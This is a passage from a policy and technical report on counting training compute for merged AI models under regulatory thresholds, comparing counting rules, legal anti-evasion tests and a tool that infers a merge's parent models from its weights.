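A new-compute rule counts only the compute that the merge's maker used. The narrow version counts only the merging step. A wider version also counts any of the parents' training that the maker paid for.

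A relative test starts from the parent with the most training behind it, p, and works out how much the merge adds to it:

r = [U(m) − U(p)] / U(p)

A discounted sum counts the largest parent, p₁, in full and multiplies the others by a weight w between 0 and 1:

W(m) = W(p₁) + w × [W(p₂) + … + W(pₙ)]

With w = 1 this is the plain sum, and with w = 0 it is the largest-parent rule.

The table applies all of these to the six cases: (A) two fine-tunes of a 70-billion-parameter model, (B) four generations of pairwise merges, (C) TNG's three-parent Chimera, (D) ten checkpoints of one run, (E) ten models that one developer trained separately, and (F) two unrelated public models. The counts are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10.

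| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 12.6 | 11.5 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 30 | 14.2 |
| Count-once | 6.3 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 30 | 14.2 |
| Largest parent | 6.3 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| New compute, narrow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New compute, wide | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 30 | 0 |
| Discounted sum, w = 0.3 | 8.2 | 2.1 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 11.1 | 9.8 |
| Relative test | 1% | 1–15% | About 20% | 0% | 900% | 80% |

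The zeros stand for amounts too small to show. The counts leave out fine-tuning, as before, but the relative test has to include it because the extra parents in cases A and B add only fine-tuning compute. The percentages for those two cases assume that each fine-tune used 1% as much compute as pre-training.

### Counting each run once

Count-once puts cases A to D below the threshold and leaves E at 30, the amount of compute its developer used. It also creates no loophole for pooled training. If a merge is above the threshold under the plain sum but below it under count-once, all the training anyone did on the weights behind it came to less than the threshold.

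Erben and colleagues recommend this rule in their study for the Joint Research Centre. For models trained on different data, they would count a shared base once and add the compute each model used separately. For checkpoints, they would add only the training done between one checkpoint and the next. In case D, that is 91% of the run for the first checkpoint and 1% for each of the other nine, which adds up to one full run.

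Their study came out in October 2025, three months after the European Commission's guidelines, and does not represent the Commission's position. The pool of experts behind it also gave input on the guidelines, so it is a little odd that paragraph 121 of the guidelines doesn't mention shared bases.

The plain sum needs one number from each parent, whereas count-once needs a list of the training runs behind each parent. Every model's page would have to include this list, and someone making a merge would combine the parents' lists and remove the duplicates. This is much less work than reconstructing a family tree. A merge 34 generations below Llama-3-8B could have hundreds of ancestors but only one large run on its list.

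The small runs would be hard to count, since a long lineage may include dozens of fine-tunes by people who kept no records. Erben and colleagues' rule would help by letting developers leave operations out of detailed tracking if those operations together made up less than 20% of total training compute, unless the regulator specifically asked about them. If each fine-tune used 1% of the pre-training compute, a merge could include up to 24 of them and stay within that limit.

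Heim and Koessler would go further and count only pre-training. They point out that scaling laws describe pre-training, and that people fine-tune the same model so often that measuring its compute again each time is impractical. For most hobby merges, this would mean just looking up the base model's pre-training compute. A regulator would still have to decide whether to count continued pre-training, which can account for a large share of a code model's compute.

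The base model's developer holds the underlying records. Erben and colleagues list what a regulator should be able to request, including the chips used in each phase, how fully the developer used them, how long training took, and the assumptions behind the estimate. A hobbyist has none of this and can only copy a published figure. A regulator could make this easier by publishing one agreed figure for each popular base model. Nine base models accounted for about 85% of the recorded merges in mid-2025, so the list could be short.

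### The largest parent

Counting only the largest parent's compute exempts all four cases of double counting and the hobbyist in case F. It also fits experiments showing that, for most merges, the best parent is a better guide to ability than the parents' total compute. The maker only has to look up one figure for each parent and keep the highest, and a missing record for a small parent doesn't change the result.

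But it misses case E completely. The developer used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, yet the merge counts as only 3 × 10^24, and that count would be the same with a hundred such models.

Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommend this rule for a mixture of experts built from existing models. If ten models were trained with 10^25 FLOP each, they would count the combined model as 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. They argue that such a model, like an ensemble, mostly draws on abilities the original models already had. They admit that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. Since they know of no evidence that this would become common, they prefer the practical rule and suggest that regulators reconsider if developers begin to exploit it.

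Taken together, their recommendations would give case E's developer quite different counts for the same training:

| How the developer combines the ten models | Recommended count | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Merges their weights | Each distinct run once | 3 × 10^25 |
| Builds a mixture of experts from them | Largest model only | 3 × 10^24 |
| Runs them side by side as an ensemble | No adding up | 3 × 10^24 for each model |

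This seems backwards, because the lower count would go to the mixture of experts, which benefited far more from the training than plain averaging did in the FlexOlmo experiments. The European Commission's guidelines avoid this problem because paragraph 121 also covers models built from pre-existing weights.

### What the maker spent

An obvious flaw in the narrow new-compute rule is that any developer, including one training a frontier model, could remove nearly all of its compute from the count by averaging its own checkpoints. In case D, a laboratory that averaged its last ten checkpoints would reduce its count from 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP to about 2 × 10^11.

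The wide version is much better and sorts all six cases in the table correctly. It exempts every hobbyist, counts the laboratory's run once, and counts case E in full. The laws in California and New York contain a similar rule, since they cover only people who themselves used enough compute to reach the threshold.

It misses a pool with more than one member. If ten companies each trained one of case E's models and an eleventh merged them, the eleventh would have used almost no compute, and each of the others would be at 3 × 10^24. To count the pool, a regulator would have to show that the companies were working together.

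An honest maker can easily supply this information, because people know how much compute they have used. Regulators could also check it. Erben and colleagues explain that cloud companies already collect usage data for billing and could use it to estimate the size of a customer's training run. They add that a determined developer might avoid this by splitting the work among several cloud companies.

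### A percentage of the original

The EU's one-third criterion is a relative test for people who modify a model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose a lower figure for fine-tuning under President Biden's executive order. To separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining in disguise, they would count fine-tuning towards the threshold only if it used more than 15% of the original model's compute, whether in one step or several.

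Their figure comes from the smallest improvement that anyone could reliably detect. In DeepMind's Chinchilla study of scaling laws, a model's loss varied by about 1%, so a developer would need a drop of about 2% to be 95% sure that extra training had helped. Pistillo and Villalobos take loss to fall with compute raised to the power of 0.15, which gives:

0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

A 2% drop therefore takes 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%. By the same formula, a third more compute lowers the loss by 4.2%, so the EU's criterion requires roughly twice the improvement. Both calculations probably overstate the effect of extra compute. In the Chinchilla study, an exponent of that size applies only to the part of the loss that more training can remove. A 2% drop in the whole loss would therefore take considerably more than 14.4% extra compute, which is a point in favour of the EU's higher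 figure.

Applied to merges, with shared training counted once, both tests exempt cases A and D. They also exempt case B, though sixteen different fine-tunes would bring its added compute to just under 15%. For case C, the result depends on the threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that the training that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1 used about 20% of R1's total compute. If R1-0528 took a similar amount in a separate run, merging R1 into it would add about 20% more compute, which is above the 15% threshold but below one third.

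Both tests flag E and F. But a merge can get past them if its parents share most of their training. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP on a shared run and 9 × 10^23 on each of three branches. Every branch has 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP behind it, just under the EU threshold, and their merge has 1.17 × 10^25. The other two branches add 18% to the first, so the 15% test flags the merge and the one-third test doesn't. (The EU would still catch this developer if one company did everything, because its guidelines treat the branches as one model.)

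A relative test also doesn't account for size. Merging two unrelated models with 1.5 billion parameters each would add about 100% to the compute of either one, and the result would pose no threat. Pistillo and Villalobos answer a similar worry by noting that 15% of a 10^26 FLOP training run costs over $15 million, which only large organisations can afford. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 15% of pre-training would cost about $75,000. So a percentage can help decide whether a merge is a new model, but an absolute threshold is still needed to decide whether that model deserves attention.

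The test needs more information than count-once does. Its result depends on the compute used for fine-tuning and continued pre-training, so small contributions matter more, and the people who have those figures are often hobbyists.

Compute is used here as a proxy for how much a model has changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a companion study for the Joint Research Centre, propose measuring the change in behaviour directly, by testing both versions, or estimating it from proxies such as the compute and data used. They set no numerical threshold and call for experiments to test whether the proxies predict changes in behaviour. Averaging uses no data and almost no compute, so both proxies would be near zero even if the merged model no longer refused requests that its parents refused.

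### Weighting compute by what it achieves

Ideally, a merge's count would equal the compute needed to train an equally capable model in a single run. Pistillo and Villalobos apply this idea to other ways of reusing models. They want regulators to account for compute savings of up to about tenfold when a developer uses an old model to help train a new one, and of 20 to 76% when a developer enlarges an existing model instead of starting again. To account for a 76% saving, a regulator would multiply the compute actually used by about four. The principle raises the count in these cases, but for merges it would usually give a count below the plain sum of the parents' compute.

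Heim and Koessler list a related measure, effective compute, among those that track risk better than raw compute but are much harder to measure. It is hard to measure for merges because the right weight for each parent depends on how the parents were made. Merging ten fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B brought roughly the same gain as a fifth more compute, so each extra parent should get a weight of about 0.02. FlexOlmo's experts, which its developers planned to combine, should get a weight close to 1 for the training they didn't share. *MeMo* (2026) reports that a merge of two separately fine-tuned models scored 11 to 19 percentage points below one model trained on both sets of data with the same total amount of fine-tuning, which again suggests a weight below 1.

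The table uses 0.3 because only a single weight between about 0.26 and 0.33 puts all six cases on the right side of the threshold. For a weight w, case E is classified correctly only if 3 + 27w is more than 10, and case F only if 7.9 + 6.3w is less than 10. It is luck that one weight works for all six cases. If the developer in case E had trained eight models instead of ten, the discounted sum would be 9.3, and the rule would miss a project that used 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If both models in case F had been as large as Qwen2.5-72B, the sum would be 10.3, and the rule would catch the hobbyist.

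Nobody has the information needed to set better weights. A regulator would have to commission experiments on each kind of merge and repeat them as methods improved. Makers would then have to work out which kind of merge they had made, and a developer close to the threshold would have good reason to choose the kind with the lowest weight.

### The case for the plain sum

The plain sum is easier than these alternatives. Nobody has to find out whether two parents share a base model. The maker of a merge looks up one number for each parent, adds them and puts the total on the model's page, where the next person can use it.

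Under the plain sum, developers also gain nothing by lying about shared training, because it wouldn't change the count. Under count-once, a developer who trained ten models separately could cut the count to about a tenth by claiming that they all came from one run, and a regulator would have to prove otherwise.

If the parents' figures are right, the plain sum is never less than the compute that went into the merged model's weights. Someone who thinks a single uncontrolled model could cause a catastrophe may accept a lot of overcounting to get that guarantee. Merging methods are also improving, and combined models sometimes perform better than their compute would suggest, as the largest Branch-Train-Merge ensemble did.

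The plain sum overcounts the simplest merges, those of two fine-tunes, by no more than a factor of two, which is not large by the standards of the field. Erben and colleagues note that hardware-based and parameter-based estimates for the same model can differ by up to the same factor, and that thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten. Heim and Koessler want a first filter to use something that is easy to measure early, and they accept precautionary duties at that stage if regulators can lift the ones that prove unnecessary. A plain sum followed by a quick review could meet both conditions.

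These arguments are good for a merge of two models, but they weaken with every generation. By case B the overcount is sixteenfold, far larger than any normal error in estimating compute. Catching too many models is also a problem for regulators. Erben and colleagues think thresholds work best when they pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but at 10^25 FLOP the plain sum might add about 7,000 merges.

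They also recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP. All six cases would then fall below it under each of these counts, including the plain sum. This would help hobbyists for a while, but four more generations of pairwise merging would bring case B up to the new threshold.

A sensible compromise would be to use the plain sum by default, but let makers who name the shared base model count it only once. Makers would then benefit from recording a merge's parents accurately, whereas the plain sum alone gives them a reason to omit the names. The compromise would suit a reporting law better than a treaty banning merges above a cap, because under a ban makers would need a ruling on the lower count before publishing.

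### Why E and F look the same

Count-once still leaves case F at 14.2, above the threshold. A better formula can't solve this in general. Suppose the hobbyist downloads ten unrelated public models, each trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and combines them. The merge then has the same list of training runs behind it as case E.

Any rule based only on the parents' compute must give these two merges the same count. The plain sum and count-once put both over the threshold, the largest-parent rule leaves both under it, and a discounted sum changes both counts equally. Only the wide new-compute rule gives them different counts, because it also depends on who paid for the training.

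## Telling hobby merges from evasion by other tests

The developer in case E trains ten models and merges them, while the hobbyist in case F merges two public ones. They differ in what they trained themselves, how they got the parent models and perhaps what they intended. Lawmakers have used tests based on such differences for decades, because people also split cash deposits and company takeovers to stay under thresholds.

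### Common control

A common-control test counts the parents' training compute only if the maker of the merge, or a company in the same group, did the training or paid for it. This would exempt TNG's R1T2, whose parents' training compute adds up to close to 10^25 FLOP, because another company, DeepSeek, trained all three.

The test needs a definition of a group, and EU law on company takeovers has two that could work. The Merger Regulation of the European Union (2004) defines control broadly, as the possibility of "decisive influence" over a company through ownership, contracts or any other means. Officials use this definition to decide whether a deal is a takeover. To decide whether the companies are large enough for a review, they add up the turnover of the company, its owners, its subsidiaries and its sister companies. They identify these companies with a narrower definition, based mostly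 on who has more than half of the capital, the votes or the board seats.

In its 2008 guidance on the regulation, the European Commission explains that the list is narrower because officials must be able to verify the result easily. That is a good reason to use the list for merges too, since a hobbyist could answer its questions in a minute. The turnover rules also leave out sales between companies in one group so that no revenue counts twice, just as count-once keeps a shared training run from counting twice.

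A common-control test would wrongly catch some experiments. Suppose a company trains a 70-billion-parameter model with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, replaces it a year later with a new version trained from scratch with the same amount of compute, and then averages the two to see what happens. The summed compute is 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, but the result would probably be worse than either model. The test would also miss independent companies that pool their models, because no single group controls the training.

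### Parents that were already public

Under a public-parent test, a parent's training doesn't count if anyone could already download the parent and the maker of the merge had no part in training it. This exempts the hobbyist in case F. A practical argument for the test is that anyone can merge two public models, so placing duties on the first person to do it doesn't protect anyone from others who make the same merge later.

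The test would wrongly catch a researcher who gets a 70-billion-parameter model from its developer a month before release and merges it with Qwen2.5-72B. The same merge would be exempt a month later. A short grace period for models that later become public would fix this.

The public-parent test would miss pooled training by developers who publish their models. Such a pool at least leaves evidence, since a regulator can download and test every parent. The test also doesn't measure danger. It would exempt a merge of public models even if the merge had lost its parents' refusals or performed better than expected.

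### Signs of a joint plan

A joint-plan test treats several training runs as one project if their developers intended to combine the results. Signs of that intent could include an agreement between the developers, simultaneous training, shared data and a shared design. The test would exempt the company that averaged its old and new models, because it trained each as a separate product.

American banking law has a rule that depends on intent. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, including smaller ones that together pass that amount in a single day. Deposits on different days aren't added together, but the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to split deposits "for the purpose of evading" the report, or to help someone do so. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

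According to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), the government has to prove that a person split transactions, knew that banks report large ones and intended to avoid the report. In 1994 the Supreme Court added that the person must have known that splitting was illegal. Congress responded by deleting the word "willfully" from the law, so prosecutors no longer have to prove that the person knew it was illegal.

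Investigators at the tax agency mostly inferred intent from the pattern of deposits. TIGTA found that the government had taken $17.1 million of legally obtained money in 231 cases. Investigators usually interviewed the owners only after seizing the money. In 54 investigations the owners gave a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those the auditors found no evidence that anyone had considered it. The Institute for Justice's *Treasury Inspector General* (2017) quotes the audit's finding that 91% of 278 investigations involved legally obtained money. The institute is a law firm that campaigned against the seizures.

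Congress created the reports to help detect other crimes, but most of the people caught had no known connection to any. The owners may still have been guilty of splitting deposits, which is illegal even when the money was earned legally. In October 2014 the agency stopped pursuing such cases except in unusual circumstances. The number of investigations with civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in fiscal year 2015.

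The equivalent pattern for AI would be a series of models just below a compute threshold. A developer might stay below it because of its budget, or because its customers' hardware can't run anything larger. It might also make smaller models to avoid the duties, which a threshold allows. A joint-plan test that relied on patterns would wrongly catch a merge of two university models whose makers had independently followed the same published recipe, used the same public data and finished in the same month. It would also miss cooperation that left no evidence, and developers who decided to combine their models only after training them.

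EU takeover law has a more precise test, which treats two deals as one if neither would have happened without the other. The European Commission normally looks for a contract that makes each deal conditional on the other. Without one, it considers the companies' economic aims, their own statements and whether they signed the deals at the same time. For models, the test would be whether each developer would have trained its model without the others. FlexOlmo's experts would clearly count together, since their developers trained each one alongside the same frozen expert so that they could combine them later. By contrast, DeepSeek's R1 and V3-0324 would have been useful products without TNG's merge.

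The regulation also has a rule that officials can apply without evidence of a plan. If the same parties make two or more deals within two years, officials treat them as a single deal made on the date of the last one. The rule prevents a seller from handing over a business in pieces to avoid a review, and it applies even if the deals concern different industries. It doesn't apply if another company joins only some of the deals.

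A version for merges could add up all the large training runs that one group carried out within two years, if the group then merged the resulting models. A regulator could apply it to case E by checking dates and ownership. The rule would wrongly catch the company that averaged its old and new models, trained a year apart. It also wouldn't cover ten separate companies whose models an eleventh merged, and a regulator would still need evidence of a plan in that case.

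### A minimum size

A size test limits duties to makers whose revenue or budget is above a set level, as California and New York do for their heavier duties. It would exempt a hobbyist who publishes six versions of a 70-billion-parameter merge, each with a different λ. But if the law simply summed the parents' compute, it would still wrongly cover a retailer with $600 million in revenue that averaged two fine-tunes of a 70-billion-parameter model to answer customers' questions.

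Revenue is a better guide to whether a developer can afford the paperwork than to whether its model is dangerous. A revenue test would miss a laboratory that has investors but no sales. Case E's developer could be one, since renting the chips would cost only about $21 million. A test based on training spending would catch that developer, but at a given chip price, measuring spending is nearly the same as counting compute.

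EU takeover law has a more useful size test. Under its main test, the companies' combined worldwide turnover must exceed €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU, so one enormous company isn't enough to trigger a review. A rule for merges could similarly require at least two parents to each have a large amount of training that they don't share. Two fine-tunes of one base model would not meet that condition, however large the base was.

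### What the merge can do

A capability test imposes duties only if the merge performs about as well as the most advanced models. It would exempt the average of fourteen 8-billion-parameter fine-tunes, which should score like other models of that size. A stricter version would impose duties only if the merge is clearly better than its best parent. R1T2 would be exempt under that version, since it scored below its parent R1-0528 on all four tests TNG reported.

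The test could wrongly catch a merge with an inflated score, since one parent may have memorised the test questions, or the maker may have tried hundreds of recipes and published the one that happened to score highest. Private questions would help with both problems. The test would also miss any dangerous ability it didn't measure, and an ordinary capability test doesn't show whether a model has stopped refusing harmful requests.

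Comparing a merge with its parents is hard, partly because different methods can give different results. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest comparing either overall profiles of ability or answers to individual questions. If a merge and its parent each answer 80% of questions correctly, one could still be right where the other is wrong on up to 40% of the test. They also find no objective point at which a changed model becomes a distinct one, so policymakers would have to choose a threshold.

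A base model's developer could save hobbyists this work by assessing likely changes in advance, if it had a way to do so. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, changes to a high-risk system don't count as substantial if the provider foresaw them in its original assessment. But Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can put limits on how much fine-tuning will change a general-purpose model's behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon. This problem also affects merges, because their parents are usually fine-tunes.

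Most merges have few users, so requiring every maker to run tests before publishing would be excessive. A better approach is to use tests to lift duties from merges flagged by a compute count, and to let the regulator test popular merges itself.

### A presumption that the maker can rebut

Under a rebuttable presumption, the maker of a merge above the threshold has duties unless they prove a fact that removes them. The EU uses such a presumption for its systemic-risk class. Someone who merged two fine-tunes of Llama 3 70B would be exempt if they could show that both share a base model, because counting that model's compute only once brings the total down to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold.

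This test would wrongly catch a hobbyist with an equally harmless merge whose parents' pages have since disappeared. It would also miss a merge whose count was too low to raise the presumption, or whose maker had convincing but false records.

Who has to provide the proof matters a great deal for people without lawyers. TIGTA quotes a newspaper report that owners of seized money had to prove their innocence and that many gave up. A hobbyist would probably give up sooner and delete the merge. Under a fair presumption, the regulator would accept a short list of simple facts, such as links to the parent models' public pages, and the duties would be suspended until it replied.

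### Compute plus a review of consequences

*The regulation of fine-tuning*, by legal scholar Philipp Hacker and operations management scholar Matthias Holweg, proposes a test for when someone who changes a general-purpose model should become a provider under the EU AI Act. The test combines a compute threshold with a judgement about risk. They argue that the answer should ideally depend on whether the change substantially increases a relevant risk, such as discrimination, harmful false statements or help with chemical or nuclear weapons.

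They first consider two simpler approaches. A regulator could treat every fine-tune as a substantial change until thorough testing showed otherwise, but this would be too much work for most of the people who fine-tune models. It could instead rely on compute alone, as the AI Office proposed in April 2025. This rule is clear and easy to apply, but even a small amount of fine-tuning can make a model misbehave in unexpected ways, and some changes, such as new standing instructions, involve no training.

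Their own test has two parts, and either can make the modifier a provider:

1. The modification uses at least a third of the compute that went into the original model.
2. A review of consequences finds a major new risk, however little compute the modification used.

The review comes from failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a product could fail and rank them by how severe, how frequent and how easy to notice each would be. The review also considers everyone the model could affect.

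Hacker and Holweg give examples of how this would work. Fine-tuning a model on carefully chosen industrial data normally raises no major concern, while fine-tuning it on hate speech does. Connecting a model to a company's ordinary archive is fine, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear safety agency might not be. Changing a model's weights to remove its refusals would normally count as substantial even if it took very little compute.

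The consequences would also be less drastic than they are now, when a modifier either becomes a provider or has no duties for the model. Someone who made a substantial change would assess its risks before release, in proportion to the change, while someone who made a minor change would only do the review and record it. Small firms could use templates but would still be liable for any harm. The heaviest duties would apply only if the new risk were systemic.

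Their list of modifications runs from prompts to distillation and doesn't include merging. If only the merging step counted, the compute part would have almost no effect on merges, so the result would depend on the review. That could work quite well. Reviewers would need to look closely at a merge in which a model without refusals makes up half the average, but not at one that averages fourteen ordinary role-play models.

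The modifier carries out the review, and finding a major risk brings more duties, so the modifier has a strong incentive not to find one. The boundary is also vague. Compliance professionals writing on artificialintelligenceact.eu complain that it is already unclear which changes to a model are substantial. They describe a cautious approach, in which businesses document every change, and a pragmatic one, in which businesses act only on clear changes in behaviour or high compute. A hobbyist would almost certainly choose the pragmatic one.

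The test also depends on knowing what a model is for. Hacker and Holweg would accept a change that made one risk worse if it reduced others that mattered more for the intended purpose. But Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that general-purpose models have no intended purpose in the Act's sense. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, also warns that the purpose and risk class of such systems can be hard to identify. Someone who merges two chat models and publishes the result may not know what people will use it for.

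Hacker and Holweg recommend running the same tests on the original and the modified model and studying the differences, but a merge has more than one original. With two parents, that means three rounds of tests, and the answer may depend on which parent the merge is compared with. If someone averages a chat model with its own base model, the result may be less safe than the chat model but safer than the base model. The sensible baseline for this test is whatever the public could already do with the parents, which is a higher bar than either parent's refusals.

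The hybrid test does not separate cases E and F either. Hacker and Holweg support the April draft's sum test, which compared the combined compute of the original and the modification with 10^25 FLOP, because it stops several companies from avoiding the duties by dividing up the work. If the modification included the other parents' training, both cases would exceed the threshold, with sums of 3 × 10^25 for case E and 1.4 × 10^25 for case F. If it included only the merging step, neither case would exceed it.

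### Agreements between states

Rules about intent work badly between states. A prosecutor can search a bank customer's papers and question witnesses in court, but it would be hard to investigate a government this way. The government might describe two national laboratories as unrelated and keep their correspondence secret. A false accusation would also do more damage than mistakenly seizing a customer's money, because the accused state might leave the agreement.

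The mechanical parts of banking and takeover law carry over better. Regulators need only dates and amounts to add up one day's deposits, and only dates and names to apply the two-year takeover rule. Under Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, developers would need approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors would already have a record of who carried out each large run and when. They could add up one laboratory's recent runs without asking why it carried them out.

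Control is harder to define for laboratories that a state owns. The European Commission says that under EU takeover law, two companies with the same state owner may still count as separate if each has an independent power of decision. That test is reasonable for two state railways, but in an AI treaty it would lead to disputes over how independent a national laboratory is. Holding each state responsible for all the laboratories it owns would be simpler.

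States could also avoid the question of intent by requiring the holder of a merged model to account for its parents. The holder would have to show that each parent was public or that its training was already in the inspectors' records. If the holder couldn't show either, that parent's training would count in full. The parties could agree on a list of models that were public when the treaty took effect, which would protect people who merge older models. The lesson of the American seizures, that a suspicious pattern should lead to an inspection before a penalty, applies here too.

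### Applying the tests to cases E and F

A reporting law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP could combine the tests in four steps:

1. Count each distinct training run once. If the total is below the threshold, the maker has no duties.
2. Leave out the runs behind any parent that was already public, unless the maker or its group trained that parent or paid for its training.
3. Put those runs back if the regulator can show that the parents' developers planned to combine them.
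4. If the total is still above the threshold, presume that the duties apply, and let the maker lift them by showing that the merge is far less capable than the most advanced models.

The regulator could also test a merge that step 2 had exempted, and impose duties from then on if the merge matched the most advanced models. The table applies the steps to cases E and F and three variations, with compute in units of 10^24 FLOP.

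| Case | After step 1 | After step 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: one developer trains and merges ten models | 30 | 30 | Duties, unless tests lift them |
| Ten companies give unpublished models to an eleventh, which merges them | 30 | 30 | Duties for the eleventh, unless tests lift them |
| Ten companies publish their models and an eleventh merges them | 30 | 0 | No duties unless the regulator proves a plan |
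| F: a hobbyist merges two unrelated public models | 14.2 | 0 | No duties |
| A hobbyist merges ten unrelated public models | 30 | 0 | No duties |

Cases A to D stop at step 1. The developer's size is not a factor, because the hobbyist in case F is already free and the developer in case E might have no revenue.

Case E's developer could still end up without duties. Models trained separately from the start usually can't be averaged, so the merge might perform very badly, and the developer could prove it with a few tests. If the developer found a way to combine them that worked, the tests would show that too, and the duties would stay.

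The ten companies that publish their models are the hardest to deal with because, until the regulator finds evidence of a plan, their merge looks the same as one by a hobbyist who downloaded ten unrelated models. A regulator that presumed a plan would treat the hobbyist like the companies, but if it waited for evidence, it might never find any and would have to rely on testing the merged model.

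## Finding out what a merge was made from

A regulator has to know what a merge's parents were to count their shared training only once, or to leave out parents that were already public. Makers of merges can list the parents on Hugging Face, but they don't have to, and nobody checks what they write. Software can also infer a model's ancestry from its weights. This method is accurate enough to help settle a dispute about one file, but running it on every file on the site would lead to many wrong accusations.

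### What makers write down

A model's page on Hugging Face begins with a block of metadata, which can include a field called base_model. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, this field lists one model for a fine-tune and two or more for a merge. The site then infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a compressed copy or a merge, unless the uploader specifies it. The field doesn't record mixing proportions or training compute. It usually lists only the immediate parents, so finding the original base model means tracing the links back through every generation, which can't be done past a model whose field is empty.

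A 2024 version of mergekit (Goddard, 2024) wrote a page that listed the parents and reproduced the whole recipe, including each parent's share. But it put a parent in the base_model field only if it found that parent on Hugging Face. If someone merged two models, kept the result on their own disk and used it in a second merge, the second merge's page would show only a folder name for the first. Many merges also include the recipe as a separate file, which takes up 433 bytes of the 16.1 GB repository for mergekit-community's *mergekit-slerp-eundxnq*. The maker can edit or delete both the page and the file.

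*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parentage, citing Horwitz and colleagues. But Horwitz and colleagues wrote that over 60% of models had no description page and that fewer than 30% named a parent. Their figure for missing pages looks too high, since Laufer and colleagues found pages for 67% of models. An undated count in Librarian Bots' *Base model explorer* shows base-model information for 38% of about 887,000 models, somewhat above Horwitz and colleagues' figure for named parents. Some of the models without this information were trained from scratch and have no parent to name. Parents are probably documented more often for merges than for the average model, because mergekit fills in the names by default.

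Count-once would also need each maker to copy a list of training runs from the parents' pages, and people on Hugging Face often fail to pass information on. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, studied datasets with a complete licence and copyright notice, which anyone redistributing the material has to preserve. Only 28% of the models trained on those datasets kept the notice.

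### How modelDNA compares two models

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights so little that they still closely resemble the base model's. Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA, a free program from July 2026, uses this resemblance to identify a model's ancestors without downloading the whole model.

It starts by taking a sample. From each large table of weights, the program reads 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive numbers. It calculates the positions from the table's job, layer and size, so it samples any two models with the same layout in exactly the same places. For a 7-billion-parameter model this means reading 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB, which takes around two minutes. The program condenses the result into a fingerprint of about 1.5 MB, with four kinds of evidence:

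- how widely the weights vary in each layer
- the small lists of scaling numbers and offsets between the large tables
- a sample of the weights themselves
- the largest singular values of some tables, which describe a table's overall shape and stay the same if someone rotates its coordinates

The program then compares the fingerprint with those of 37 well-known base models. For the sampled weights, it uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. A statistical model combines the four kinds of evidence into a probability of descent. The program reports a match if the probability is 0.90 or more, and only suggestive evidence if it is between 0.50 and 0.90.

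### Recovering the recipe

If a merge is a weighted average of its parents, a sample of the merge is the same weighted average of the parents' samples. The program can therefore look for the shares that best reproduce the merge's fingerprint. Write y for the merge's sample, x₀ for the base model's, and x₁ to xₙ for those of the candidate parents. The shares have to add up to 1, so the base model's share is whatever the others leave over, and the problem becomes:

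y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + … + βₙ(xₙ − x₀)

Take the three-parameter merge of the code and Japanese fine-tunes again. Compared with the base model, the code fine-tune changed the parameters by +0.08, 0 and −0.04, the Japanese one by −0.04, +0.10 and 0, and the merge by +0.02, +0.05 and −0.02. If a is the code share and b the Japanese share:

0.08a − 0.04b = 0.02

0.10b = 0.05

−0.04a = −0.02

The last two equations give a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, which also satisfy the first. The base model's share is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so this was an equal merge of the two fine-tunes. A real fingerprint gives hundreds of thousands of equations, and no shares satisfy them all exactly because of rounding and the merging method. The program therefore picks the shares that minimize the sum of the squared errors, a procedure called constrained least squares.

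Subtracting the base model is essential because two fine-tunes of the same base are more than 99% similar, so tiny errors would otherwise change the answer completely. The subtraction leaves only each fine-tune's changes from the base, which usually point in unrelated directions and are easy to tell apart.

Adding a second parent always improves the fit a little, even if that parent had nothing to do with the model. The program therefore labels a model a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the error that the best single parent leaves. An ordinary fine-tune can reach about 25%.

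### How well it works

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the program on 15 models whose parentage the publishers had documented, with eight candidate parents. They expected the program to decline two of the 15, and it did. It picked the right parent for each of the other 13. It also made no false match in 107 comparisons between unrelated models, the closest of which scored 0.66.

They also tried to recover published recipes. Monarch-7B is a merge of three fine-tunes made with DARE and TIES, with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The program estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, but classified the result as ambiguous because DARE's random deletions left so much noise that the mixture removed only 22% of the error. For a SLERP merge of two Mistral fine-tunes, the program recovered almost perfectly how the shares varied from layer to layer.

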